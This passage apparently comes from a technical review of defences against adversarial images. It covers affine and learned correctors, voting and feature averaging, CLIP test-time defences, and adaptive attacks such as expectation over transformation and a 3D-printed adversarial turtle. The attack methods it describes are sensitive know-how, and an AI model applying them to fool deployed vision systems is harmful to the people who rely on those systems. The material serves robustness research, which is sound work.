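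On ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained the defense transformer and HGD on FGSM images alone and tested them with three classifiers. The defense transformer reached between 74.3% and 74.8% accuracy on PGD-100 images and about 61% on stAdv images. It led HGD on stAdv by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, far smaller than its lead on deformed CIFAR images.

They tried three further attacks on CIFAR-10. The defense transformer got 63.5% of images right under functional attacks, which alter colours by a common rule (HGD got 9.0%), and 64.8% under an attack that changes a single pixel (HGD got 53.6%). The most relevant attack is expectation over transformation, which averages over random transformations to find perturbations that survive them. The defense transformer's accuracy was lowest there, at 50.7%, but still far above HGD's 20.7%.

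Another test used a defense transformer trained for ResNet-56 to protect VGG-16, a different convolutional network, against attacks computed on VGG-16. Accuracy on PGD-10 images was 81.0%, ten points lower than for ResNet-56, compared with 69.0% for HGD. On stAdv images, accuracy was 80.6% with the transformer and 31.6% with HGD. The correction is therefore not entirely specific to the classifier it was trained with.

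Li and colleagues show where corrected examples end up only for a toy dataset with two classes. The defense transformer moved every attacked example of one class into the region that the classifier assigns to that class, and they describe this as mapping the examples back to the distribution of the correct class. But a classifier's region extends far beyond the data, so landing in it restores the label without showing that the examples returned to that distribution. If the toy examples are points in a plane and the map acts on their coordinates, the task is also much easier than for images, because two shift parameters can move any point to any other.

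### How much of the correction is affine

Li and colleagues also trained the STN without the U-Net, and with an autoencoder in its place. In the table, these CIFAR-10 results fall between those for one random map and those for HGD, which has a U-Net but no STN.

| Images | One random map | STN alone | Autoencoder and STN | U-Net and STN | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.0 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
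| FGSM | 25.2 | 57.2 | 63.8 | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| PGD-10 | 23.4 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| stAdv | 32.9 | 73.8 | 67.1 | 85.6 | 44.7 |
| ADef | 33.7 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 86.9 | 82.6 |

The STN alone gives the paper's best evidence for affine correction. It can only move and resample the picture, without access to the label at test time, yet it corrects 64.2% of PGD-10 images, nearly three times as many as a random map. It lowers accuracy on clean images by almost 15 points, much less than a random map does. STNs are hard to train, and a deeper or better-constrained one might do better, so 64.2% isn't an established upper limit for affine maps.

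The improvement may not all come from choosing a map for each image. The STN could have learned nearly the same map for every image, such as a shift of a fraction of a pixel that blurs the perturbation and barely moves the object. The paper's main results don't include a comparison with the best single fixed map or the spread of the matrices the STN predicts, either of which would show how much the choice matters.

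Adding the U-Net raises accuracy by 27 points on PGD-10 images and by 35 on FGSM images. HGD, which has no affine stage, comes within about two points of the full system on both, so changing pixel values could account for nearly all of the final score on attacks that add noise. On stAdv images, however, the STN alone beats HGD by 29 points. This advantage doesn't hold for all deformation attacks, since HGD beats the STN alone by 30 points on ADef images.

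HGD is an imperfect stand-in for the U-Net alone because it also has a different loss. The ideal comparison is a U-Net trained on the classification loss with no STN after it. Liao and colleagues had already described this network, which they call a class label guided denoiser. It is missing from the ablation table, where the ablations all keep the STN and only remove or replace the U-Net, so we can't tell how many of the 91.1 points the affine map contributes.

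The objective also permits a correction that doesn't remove the attack. A static attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier, and the U-Net is a separate network trained on attacked images with their true labels. It could learn to recognise cats itself and then add a faint pattern that pushes the frozen classifier towards "cat". Such patterns exist, since the attacker used one to push the classifier the other way. The STN could do something similar with its six parameters, recognising the cat and choosing a rotation that makes the classifier output "cat". In either case, the correcting network would be doing the classifying, and the loss would reward this as much as removing the perturbation. Checking whether $r(\tilde{x})$ resembles $-\delta$ would help to show whether the U-Net is removing the perturbation.

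### Attacked images that score higher than clean ones

On CIFAR-100, the classifier gets 75.5% of FGSM images right with the defense transformer in front. It gets only 67.2% of the clean originals right with the transformer and 71.1% without it. All three figures are for the same test images, so with the transformer, at least 8.3% of the images must be classified correctly when attacked but incorrectly when clean.

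Li and colleagues suggest that some misclassified clean images lie among the FGSM images, and that their method moves them into the distribution of clean data. If so, the method should fix these images even when they haven't been attacked. Instead, it lowers accuracy on clean images by nearly four points. It might fix some images and cause errors on more, but that doesn't explain why attacking an image first should help.

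A better explanation is label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) discovered in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* when they trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM images. The trained classifier got 76.6% of clean images right but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the size of the perturbation. As in Su and Balogh's CLIP results, the perturbation reveals the true label used to compute it, and here a network learns to recognise the pattern.

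The gradient of the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, shows how the label gets in:

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) = \sum_k \left(p_k - [k = y]\right) \nabla_x z_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $[k = y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose the classifier gives a clean photograph of a cat a probability of 90% for "dog" and 5% for "cat". With the true label, the coefficient is −0.95 for the cat score and +0.9 for the dog score, so the attack pushes the picture away from "cat" and further towards "dog". If the attacker used the classifier's own answer, "dog", as the label, the coefficients would be +0.05 and −0.1, and the attack would push away from "dog". A corrector that has learned which pattern suppresses which class could therefore work out that this is a cat, even though the classifier got the clean photograph wrong.

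Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished when the attack took many steps, presumably because the patterns are then more varied and harder to recognise. The CIFAR-100 results fit this. Accuracy on FGSM images is eight points above the defended accuracy on clean images, while accuracy on I-FGSM, PGD-10 and PGD-100 images is below or practically equal to it. HGD is less accurate on FGSM images (59.7%) than on clean ones (70.5%). That also fits, provided HGD was trained with the loss that compares the denoised image with the clean one. This loss trains HGD to reproduce the classifier's response to the clean image, including its mistakes, so recovering the true label of a misclassified image would not reduce the loss.

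Repeating the test with FGSM images computed from the classifier's own answers would be a good check. The attacked images would change only for the 28.9% of pictures that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If accuracy dropped below the clean level, the true label must have been leaking. If it didn't drop, the result would be harder to interpret, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports accuracy above the clean level even when the attack didn't use true labels. The paper suggests that after training on one-step attacks, a small step of this kind can lower the loss. This explanation also attributes the extra accuracy to a regularity in the attack.

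### Attacks through the corrector

Li and colleagues also tested the defense transformer on CIFAR-100 against attackers who know its design and weights. Under PGD-100, accuracy was 0.01% (1 of the 10,000 test images) with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 0.03% (3 images) with 8/255. Random guessing would get about 100 images right.

The defence therefore added nothing against PGD, since the undefended classifier also scored 0.03% under its own PGD-100 attack. Against stAdv and ADef, the defended classifier scored 1.8% and 11.1%, compared with 0.7% and 9.9% for the undefended classifier under the ordinary versions of those attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both their method and HGD are vulnerable, but call theirs more robust because it defends against more adversarial examples. It beats HGD by about one percentage point on stAdv and one and a half on ADef. Under PGD at 4/255, HGD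 does better, classifying six images correctly compared with one for their method.

They could have expected this result. Their PGD test follows *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018), which had reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, by running ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. The same approach works on the defense transformer because training it requires gradients to flow from the classifier through the STN to the U-Net, and an attacker only has to continue them to the image.

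A corrective rotation might still exist for each of these images. The test shows that the trained network doesn't find one when the attacker has also chosen the perturbation to mislead the network.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found that adding a learned corrector can reduce robustness. They placed HGD or one of two other denoisers in front of CIFAR-10 classifiers that were already partly resistant because they had been trained on attacked images. When attacks targeted the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy could fall well below that of the classifier alone. In one comparison, the attacked images were an average distance of 7.51 from their originals before correction and 18.68 after it.

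Zhou and colleagues trace part of the problem to training examples that are computed against the classifier alone and then kept fixed. Li and colleagues train the defense transformer on such examples too. Recomputing the attacks through the corrector during training raised accuracy but did not recover all of the loss, so Zhou and colleagues also train the corrector to withstand attack. They compute the training attacks from the classifier's internal features instead of the label, partly to avoid label leaking.

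### Later learned correctors

The code for the defense transformer is public, but there seems to be no independent replication. Later papers propose other learned correctors. *EITGAN* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues) addresses the loss of accuracy on clean images that most transformation defences cause. *DefenseFea* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to make up the difference between attacked and clean images in a latent space, a compressed numerical description of the picture. Its loss also uses the labels, so a correct answer again leaves it unclear whether the network removed the attack or recognised the object itself.

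## Choosing a transformation without knowing the label

The defence can also leave the classifier untrained and try several maps on each image, choosing among the results by a score that doesn't use the true label. The defender computes

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \, s(f(\tilde{x}))$$

and answers with $h(f^*(\tilde{x}))$. The existence experiment of Li and colleagues has the same form, with a score of 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. A deployed system needs some other $s$, one that is high for corrected images and low for images on which the attack still works.

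### Searching for the most typical pose

Most searches of this kind come from research on canonicalisation, which means turning an object to a standard pose before classifying it. Schmidt and Stober (2024), in *Tilt your Head*, start from a classifier trained on ordinary pictures and assume that each test picture has an unknown rotation, scaling or shear. Their method, inverse transformation search, applies candidate inverse maps, scores each result by the classifier's confidence, and keeps the highest. One of their confidence measures is the negative energy,

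$$s(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)},$$

which is roughly the highest class score when one class is far ahead. If the classifier has only seen upright boots, it should be most confident when the boot is upright again.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal et al., 2025) also generates transformed versions and ranks them, but it takes the score from large pre-trained models. These models were trained on so many natural images that they can rate how typical a version looks, regardless of which classifier is used afterward. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt et al., 2026) compares about twenty scores and nine search algorithms on handwritten characters, sketches, natural images and 3D point clouds. The best scores overall measured distance from the training data. The best search was random sampling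 followed by local refinement, which is consistent with the failure of purely local searches on the scattered loss landscape.

All three papers are about natural variation such as unusual poses, and none of them appears to have tested its search on adversarial images. Good results on tilted pictures wouldn't carry over, because the two problems need different transformations. By the definition Singhal and colleagues use, a canonicaliser must return the same standard version of a picture whatever its pose. An attacked photograph of an upright cat is already in the standard pose, so a perfect canonicaliser leaves it alone and the classifier still labels it "dog". Tilting the photograph by 20 degrees might disrupt the attack, but the canonicaliser would straighten the picture and realign the perturbation with the classifier.

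Singhal and colleagues also warn that an invariant answer may be wrong, since the search may settle on a version of the image unlike those the classifier was trained on. Attacks add another problem, because a typicality score is high for an image that resembles training images of any class, while distribution restoration requires it to resemble images of its true class. If an attacker moves a cat image's internal features into the middle of those for dogs, the image will get a high score even though it still shows a cat.

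In *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, Lin and Levie (2025) choose a separate pose of the input for each class. For example, they rotate the input to maximize the "horse" output, rotate it separately to maximize the "dog" output, and predict the class with the highest maximum. They train the network under this rule, so it can learn which poses of which objects should get a high output, and they apply the method to graphs and point clouds. When applied to an ordinary classifier's probabilities, the rule always returns the label of the single most confident view, because the largest class maximum is the largest probability in any view.

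### Why confidence misleads

This example and its numbers are invented. An attacker has changed a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", and the defender rotates the image to five angles.

| Rotation | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| −10° | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| 0° | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 10° | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| 20° | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| Average | 47.2% | 42.0% | 10.8% |

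The untransformed view has the highest confidence, so choosing the most confident view gives "dog". Averaging the probabilities across views gives "cat", as does a majority vote, by four to one.

The untransformed view scores highest because the attacker optimised it. PGD raises the "dog" score and lowers the "cat" score up to its last step. This also raises the negative energy, since the "dog" score soon dominates the sum. A rotation disrupts the perturbation but also makes the cat look a little less like the training images, so the classifier tends to be less confident on the corrected views than on the attacked one. High confidence is evidence of a correct answer on ordinary images, but not here, because the attack produced it.

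If an attack stops at the decision boundary, the model gives the wrong label barely more probability than the right one. Choosing the transformation that yields the most confident prediction could then work well, because almost any transformation that restores the correct label would yield a more confident prediction than the attacked image. This advantage shrinks if the attacker continues past the boundary and raises the model's confidence in the wrong label.

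Leaving out the untransformed view would fix the example, because the most confident remaining view would be the 20-degree one, with 70% for "cat". It wouldn't help if the attack still worked after one of the rotations. Suppose the 10-degree view gave 15% for "cat", 80% for "dog" and 5% for "ship". The most confident rotated view would then give "dog", and so would the average of all five views, with 51.0% against 39.2% for "cat". The vote would still give "cat", by three to two.

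The result also depends on whether the defender averages the classifier's probabilities or its scores $z_k$. In the original table, averaging scores instead of probabilities gives "dog". The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the untransformed view puts "dog" ahead by $\ln(98/1) \approx 4.6$, while the other four together put "cat" ahead by only 3.3. One view can contribute only so much to an average of probabilities because none can exceed 100%, but scores have no such limit and an attacker can drive them up.

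Su and Balogh tested an earlier defence for CLIP called R-TPT, which makes 64 versions of each image, looks for confident ones, and gives more weight to versions whose embeddings lie close together. It also adjusts the text prompts. They point out that a confident wrong view can mislead it, and that wrongly classified views can form tight clusters. Under PGD at 4/255, R-TPT averaged 33.1% accuracy over 13 datasets, while plainly averaging the predictions over nine views gave 8.6%. CLIP's accuracy on clean images was 62.6%. With a weaker attack, limited to 1/255, R-TPT reached 50.7% and plain averaging 35.4%. So confidence can help when a method combines it with other signals, although the two defences differ in too many ways to credit the confidence alone.

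### Scores from consistency and self-supervision

Another kind of score measures how stable the classifier's answer is when the image is transformed. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) measures the divergence between the classifier's output for an image, $p(x)$, and its output for a transformed copy, $p(t(x))$. The divergence is zero when the two outputs are the same. For the images the paper illustrates, the output stays fairly steady across versions when the classifier is right and changes a lot when it is wrong. Comparing the raw scores $z_k$ worked consistently better than comparing probabilities, which discard some of the information. The divergence can flag a doubtful answer, like the detectors that Tian and colleagues and Mekala and colleagues built, but it doesn't supply a better one.

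Self-supervised scores come from tasks whose answers the defender knows without any labels. For instance, a defender who rotates a picture by 90 degrees knows the angle and can check whether a network predicts it. Shi and colleagues (2021) used such tasks, including rotation prediction, to clean attacked images. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, used the requirement that different views of one picture have similar features. In 2023, Mao and colleagues instead required the features to move when the picture moves.

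Throughout this work, rotations and crops are used only to compute the self-supervised loss. The defender corrects the image with a counter-perturbation, following the gradient of that loss to change the pixel values, much as the attacker did, until the loss is small again. These methods therefore adjust thousands of numbers, whereas an affine map has six, so their success is weak evidence about whether affine correction works. Replacing the counter-perturbation with an affine map would also be difficult, because a search for the rotation that makes rotation prediction easiest would presumably return the upright image with the attack still in place.

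A counter-perturbation doesn't need a self-supervised task. Su and Balogh compare their method with a test-time counterattack that changes the pixels to move CLIP's embedding as far as possible from that of the adversarial image. They object that nothing steers the embedding towards the correct meaning. The counterattack averaged 19.7% accuracy on the 13 datasets.

### Voting over nearby poses

Combining predictions from several transformations avoids having to choose one. Engstrom and colleagues used the simplest version, which classifies several randomly transformed copies of the input and returns the most common label. Each transformation rotates the picture by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5% of its size in each direction. They tested this against attackers who rotate and shift the whole picture, not against pixel perturbations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where "worst-of-10"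 means training on the most damaging of ten random transformations, here drawn from a slightly wider range than the attacker's.

| Classifier | Clean, one view | Clean, vote | Attacked, one view | Attacked, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 98.7 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.0 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 40.2 |

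On the standard CIFAR-10 network, voting corrects about five in a hundred attacked images but lowers clean accuracy by twelve points. On the best-trained network, it raises accuracy by ten points under attack and by two points on clean images. Voting returns the most common answer among nearby poses, so it helps when the classifier is usually right in those poses and the attacker has found an exception. The standard network is wrong in too many of them. Voting also rotates an image that the attacker may already have rotated by 30 degrees, so some views are rotated by up to 45 degrees. On standard MNIST, this makes voting worse than not voting.

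These figures don't transfer to pixel attacks. Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of attack gives little protection against the other. Training CIFAR-10 networks against pixel perturbations raised accuracy under the spatial attack only from 2.8% to 6.0%, and on MNIST the same training lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2%. Li and colleagues' results for single transformations are a better guide to pixel attacks, but they don't show whether a vote would return the true label or the attacker's.

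### Averaging aligned features

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, pool inside the network. They shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to $d$ in each direction, which makes $N = (2d+1)^2$ versions, or 49 for $d = 3$. The network turns each version into a grid of features. They then shift each grid back by the same amount, so that the cat's ear lines up in all of them, and average:

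$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, \phi(g_i(x)),$$

where $g_i$ is a shift of the image, $\phi$ computes the features, and $A_i$ undoes the shift on the feature grid. The rest of the network continues from the average. No single corrected picture comes out of this, so the method can restore a label but makes no attempt to recover the image.

Averaging the aligned grids should reduce the perturbation's effect on the features. The cat contributes nearly the same features to every grid, so averaging preserves them. The perturbation's effect should differ from shift to shift, because the perturbation falls differently on the network's coarse grid. If these effects are uncorrelated, their average over $N$ shifts has about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of their typical length, or one seventh for 49 shifts.

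The condition about correlation would fail if the network handled shifts perfectly, so that moving the image only moved the features. In that case, $A_i\,\phi(g_i(\tilde{x})) = \phi(\tilde{x})$ for every shift (ignoring the borders), the 49 grids would be identical, and averaging them would leave the attack at full strength. The defence therefore relies on the network handling shifts imperfectly, as most networks do.

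The abstract reports recovering up to 68.1% of the accuracy lost in image classification. That figure is for a small vision transformer on ImageNet under a PGD attack limited to 2/255, and it uses top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's top five. Top-five accuracy was 92.9% on clean images and 82.6% on attacked images with the defence, which implies about 61% on attacked images without it. For top-one accuracy, the best recovery was 55.8%, at a limit of 4/255. The table gives top-one accuracy in per cent for three sizes of shift; on clean images it is 72.9%.

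| Attack limit | 9 shifts | 25 shifts | 49 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 57.5 | 60.4 | 62.1 |
| 2/255 | 45.9 | 51.6 | 54.9 |
| 4/255 | 27.9 | 36.4 | 42.5 |
| 8/255 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 25.8 |

The 55.8% recovery at 4/255 implies that the undefended network scored about 4%, so shifting the image by at most three pixels raised accuracy substantially, to 42.5%. Blurring can't explain this gain, because whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation. Rotations helped too, with larger gains when there were few views, and Lao and colleagues suspect that interpolation contributes. The method also works on networks without convolution or attention. On CIFAR-10, it raised an MLP-Mixer's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.03% to 65.4%.

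### Going past the average with CLIP

For CLIP, averaging the views recovers part of the accuracy lost to the attack, and moving further in the same direction recovers far more. ATAC, Su and Balogh's method, takes this longer step only if the shifts of its five views (one mirrored, four rotated) agree closely, with an average cosine above 0.85. The choice of views matters more than their number. On five datasets, accuracy under attack was 76.6% with the five standard views, but 66.4% when Su and Balogh doubled the rotations to eight and added a vertical flip. It fell to 33.1% when they applied random flips and rotations with a probability of one half. Once the step was long enough, its exact length hardly mattered.

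Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, developed a similar method, Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD). For each image, it

1. makes 31 versions: 16 random combinations of cropping, scaling and flipping, six with added noise, three with JPEG compression, three with fewer brightness levels and three with smoothing filters,
2. keeps the 16 versions on which CLIP is most confident,
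3. computes the average displacement $\bar{d}$ from the original embedding to those 16, and how well the individual displacements agree with it, and
4. moves the embedding by $2.5\,\bar{d}$ if the agreement is above 0.8, and by $\bar{d}$ otherwise.

Moving by $\bar{d}$ gives the average of the kept views. Across 15 datasets and three combinations of attack and network, that average reached 34.8% on attacked images, while a step of $2.5\,\bar{d}$ reached 92.1%. The confidence filter does less harm here than in the constructed example because the untransformed image is not among the candidates and the method doesn't rely on any single view being right.

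The jump has a geometric explanation. Under a PGD attack on the larger of two vision transformers, the cosine between $\bar{d}$ and the direction from the attacked embedding back to the clean one was about 0.95 (an angle of roughly 18 degrees). The transformed views therefore move back towards the clean image, at least in CLIP's embedding space, and this is the best evidence in this literature for something like "pulling back". However, they stop short of the clean embedding. If they cover half the distance, a step of 2.5 overshoots it by a quarter of the distance.

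DBD scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones because it goes past that point. With that transformer, accuracy on ten datasets was 67.8% on clean images and 93.8% on attacked ones. Liu and colleagues found that even when CLIP had misclassified an image before the attack, DBD classified the attacked version correctly between 85% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. As with ATAC, the perturbation reveals the true label.

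Liu and colleagues then removed the leak by computing the attack from CLIP's own predictions on the clean images. Average accuracy on six datasets was 66.8%, almost the same as the 67.5% on clean images. This suggests that the extra accuracy in the 93.8% result came entirely from the leaked labels, but also that the method can undo a static attack nearly completely without them. The method restores whichever prediction the attacker was pushing away from, whether or not it was correct.

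The recovery doesn't depend on affine maps. Accuracy on attacked images was 91.2% when only crops, scalings and flips were used to find the direction, 88.4% with only JPEG compression, which makes no geometric change, and 87.3% with only smoothing filters. Anything that disturbs the perturbation more than the object seems to reveal the direction. When Liu and colleagues applied the long step to every image, clean accuracy fell to 53.0% with the affine views, 43.9% with the filters and 55.7% with JPEG compression.

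### Adaptive tests of the pooling methods

All three pooling methods for pixel attacks come with a test against an attacker who knows the defence. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Defence and test | Static attack, no defence | Static attack, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lao and colleagues: CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | 46.4 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| ATAC: six datasets, 4/255 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 7.2 |
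| DBD: Caltech101, 1/255 | 2.1 | 98.7 | 50.8 |
| DBD: Caltech101, 4/255 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 1.3 |

The method of Lao and colleagues keeps six points of its original nine-point benefit. But the classifier in this test had been adversarially trained and already resisted the attack on its own, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would protect an ordinary classifier. Lao and colleagues also argue that the memory an adaptive attack needs protects the method. With 49 shifts, attacking one ImageNet-sized picture takes 10.6 gigabytes, compared with 346 megabytes for an ordinary attack. This protection is weak because an attacker can compute the averaged features first and then work out the gradient one shift at a time, which takes longer but needs little extra memory.

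Su and Balogh designed two attacks on ATAC. The first makes the shifts of the five views agree, which switches the correction on, and chooses the perturbation so that the correction leads to a wrong label. It reduced accuracy to the 7.2% in the table with only ten steps, and a longer attack might reduce it further. The second is designed to fool plain CLIP while keeping the correction switched off, and it reduced accuracy to 24.3%.

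Under the adaptive attack on DBD at 4/255, plain CLIP classifies 81.1% of the attacked images correctly, but CLIP with DBD classifies only 1.3% correctly, so the correction itself causes the errors on about 80% of the images. The views still agree on a direction, but that direction now points away from the true class. Liu and colleagues note that about 81% of these images exceed the agreement threshold, so a system could still flag them as attacked. However, their attack wasn't designed to stay below that threshold, whereas the second attack on ATAC was.

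## Tests against attackers who know the defence

A defender who rotates, shifts or crops each incoming image picks the parameters at random from some range. An attacker can't know which rotation the next image will get, but can learn the range and look for one perturbation that works across most of it. Affine maps make this easier because the attacker can compute exact gradients through them. They also have only six parameters, so a modest number of samples covers most of the transformations the defence can apply.

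### Preparing for every rotation at once

The linear classifier with 3,072 random weights shows how this works. An attack of 8 brightness levels lowered its "cat" score by 0.96, and a quarter turn reduced that effect to about 0.017. Suppose the defender now turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. The average effect of a perturbation $\delta$ on the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^\top T\delta\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[T^\top w\right]\right)^\top \delta,$$

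so the best perturbation follows the signs of the weights averaged over the four orientations. Quarter turns carry each pixel through four positions, and all four have the same averaged weight. The attacker's pattern therefore looks the same in every orientation. With 8 brightness levels, it lowers the score by about 0.36 whichever way the defender turns the image.

This requires a larger perturbation. Four weights of random sign partly cancel, leaving on average 37.5% of their size. Lowering a score of 0.5 to zero therefore takes a change of about 11 brightness levels, compared with 4 for an attack on a single orientation.

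For real networks, which aren't linear, the attacker can estimate the average by sampling. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this method expectation over transformation. It looks for the image

$$\arg\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_t\left[\log P(y' \mid t(\tilde{x}))\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[d(t(\tilde{x}), t(x))\right],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation, $y'$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $P$ is the probability the classifier gives to that label. The second term penalises visible differences from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The distance $d$ compares the two images after the transformation, in a colour space that roughly matches human perception. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, a few sampled transformations at each step are enough to estimate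 it.

### Moving cameras and a printed turtle

Before Athalye and colleagues' work, there was some reason to think that movement would defeat adversarial images in practice. They cite Lu and colleagues (2017), among others, for the finding that ordinary adversarial examples stop fooling classifiers when a camera captures them from varying viewpoints. A moving camera rotates and rescales the picture, so it would act as an affine defence without any added processing step.

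Athalye and colleagues tested attacks designed to withstand random transformations. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet images a random wrong label as its target and optimised an adversarial version to receive that label under random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. They then applied 1,000 new random transformations to each adversarial image. Inception-v3 assigned the target label to 96.4% of the transformed images and the correct label to 0.9%. It correctly classified 70.0% of the transformed originals.

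If every image had this 0.9% rate, a known-label search like that of Li and colleagues, with 1,000 random draws, would almost always find a transformation that restores the correct label. The rate varies between images, so the search would do worse, but it could still succeed on many images that keep the attacker's label under nearly every transformation. A corrective transformation can therefore exist for an image even when the attack has beaten the defence in practice.

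The same method works on three-dimensional objects. For a fixed pose, each pixel of a rendered object is a weighted sum of pixels from its surface pattern, plus a constant, so the calculation resembles the one for resampling a picture. Athalye and colleagues made 200 adversarial surface patterns for ten simulated objects. When these objects were rendered in random poses, the classifier gave the attacker's label 83.4% of the time and the correct label 1.1% of the time.

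They also 3D-printed an adversarial turtle and an adversarial baseball, and took 100 photographs of each from a range of viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

Athalye and colleagues report that attackers generally need a larger perturbation to withstand a wider range of transformations, as in the linear example. An image needs less change to stay adversarial under rotations of up to 30 degrees than it does if it must also withstand shifts and rescaling. Their method penalises large changes but sets no hard limit on them, so the 96.4% isn't directly comparable with results at a fixed limit such as 8/255.

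### Surviving rotation within a pixel limit

In *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) limited the perturbation to 16/255. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and rotated the adversarial images by fixed angles. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier got wrong, counting only those it gets right at the same angle without an attack. DIM is an existing attack that randomly resizes and pads the image as it runs.

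| Rotation | PGD | Affine-invariant PGD | DIM | Expectation over transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 60.0 | 85.2 | 94.9 | 82.1 |
| −15° | 75.2 | 90.3 | 97.3 | 82.2 |
| 0° | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82.3 |
| 15° | 73.1 | 88.7 | 97.7 | 82.5 |
| 30° | 56.8 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 82.4 |

The PGD column supports Lu and colleagues' finding, at least for ordinary attacks. It is also a rare measurement of how often a rotation angle chosen in advance restores the correct label. A 15-degree rotation did so for about a quarter of the PGD images, and a 30-degree rotation for about two fifths. Chance can't explain these rates, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

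Transformations reduce the success rate of the affine-invariant version of PGD far less than that of ordinary PGD, and the gap widens when several transformations are combined. With a 30-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift in each direction and a reduction to half size, ordinary PGD succeeded on 38.7% of images and the affine-invariant version on 82.0%.

Xiang and colleagues average the gradient over transformations without sampling any. Averaging a gradient over many small shifts is the same as blurring it. In polar coordinates, rotations and (approximately) small changes of scale also become shifts, so a second blur there accounts for them. This shortcut assumes that the gradient changes little when the image moves slightly. The resulting perturbations are smoother than those of DIM and contain circular patterns. This fits the linear example, where the best pattern against quarter turns was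 one that they leave unchanged. Interpolation also weakens smooth patterns less, so these perturbations are harder to remove by either of the two mechanisms that make affine corrections work.

Expectation over transformation does worse than DIM in this comparison, even with no rotation, which is odd. Xiang and colleagues ran it for 50 steps with 50 samples each, and the 82% at zero degrees suggests that their version wasn't as strong as it could have been. We therefore can't tell from the table which approach is best, but it shows that more than one attack still works after rotation.

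They also printed the images, photographed them in three settings and classified the photographs. Accuracy was 5.5% to 10.5% with DIM plus the affine-invariant method, 11.8% to 15.3% with DIM alone, and 18.0% to 24.3% with expectation over transformation.

### Cropping and rescaling

Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence matter most for defences that move the image before classifying it. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested one such defence alongside several that change pixel values. This defence takes 30 random 90-by-90-pixel crops from a 224-by-224-pixel image, each covering about a sixth of it, enlarges them to full size, and averages the classifier's predictions.

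Under four static attacks on ImageNet, the averaged predictions were right for 40–60% of images, compared with 76% for the undefended classifier on clean images. Guo and colleagues conclude that adversarial images are sensitive to the position and scale of the perturbation. They expected two of their other defences to be the hardest to get around, hoping that random choices and missing gradients would hinder an attacker. One of these defences rebuilds the image from a random sample of its pixels, and the other assembles it from small patches of clean images.

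*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-evaluated the work the following year, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. The attacker knew the classifier, the defence and the range of its random choices, but not the choices themselves. Where the defence drew transformations at random, the attack used expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws. A single draw gives a poor estimate of the gradient, so an attack that relies on one can fail even when adversarial images exist. Seven of the nine defences in the case study had this or a related gradient problem. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

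The 0% accuracy is for Guo and colleagues' whole defence, not cropping alone, but Gao and colleagues' later attack on random cropping was almost as successful.

### A random affine defence

*A Data Augmentation-based Defense Method Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks* (Zeng, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) proposed Stochastic Affine Transformation, the defence closest to affine correction. It randomly shifts each image by up to 16% of its width and height, rotates it by up to 4 degrees, and rescales it by up to 16%. Zeng and colleagues tried 1,331 combinations of these limits and chose the one that altered the picture most while keeping accuracy on clean images above 95%.

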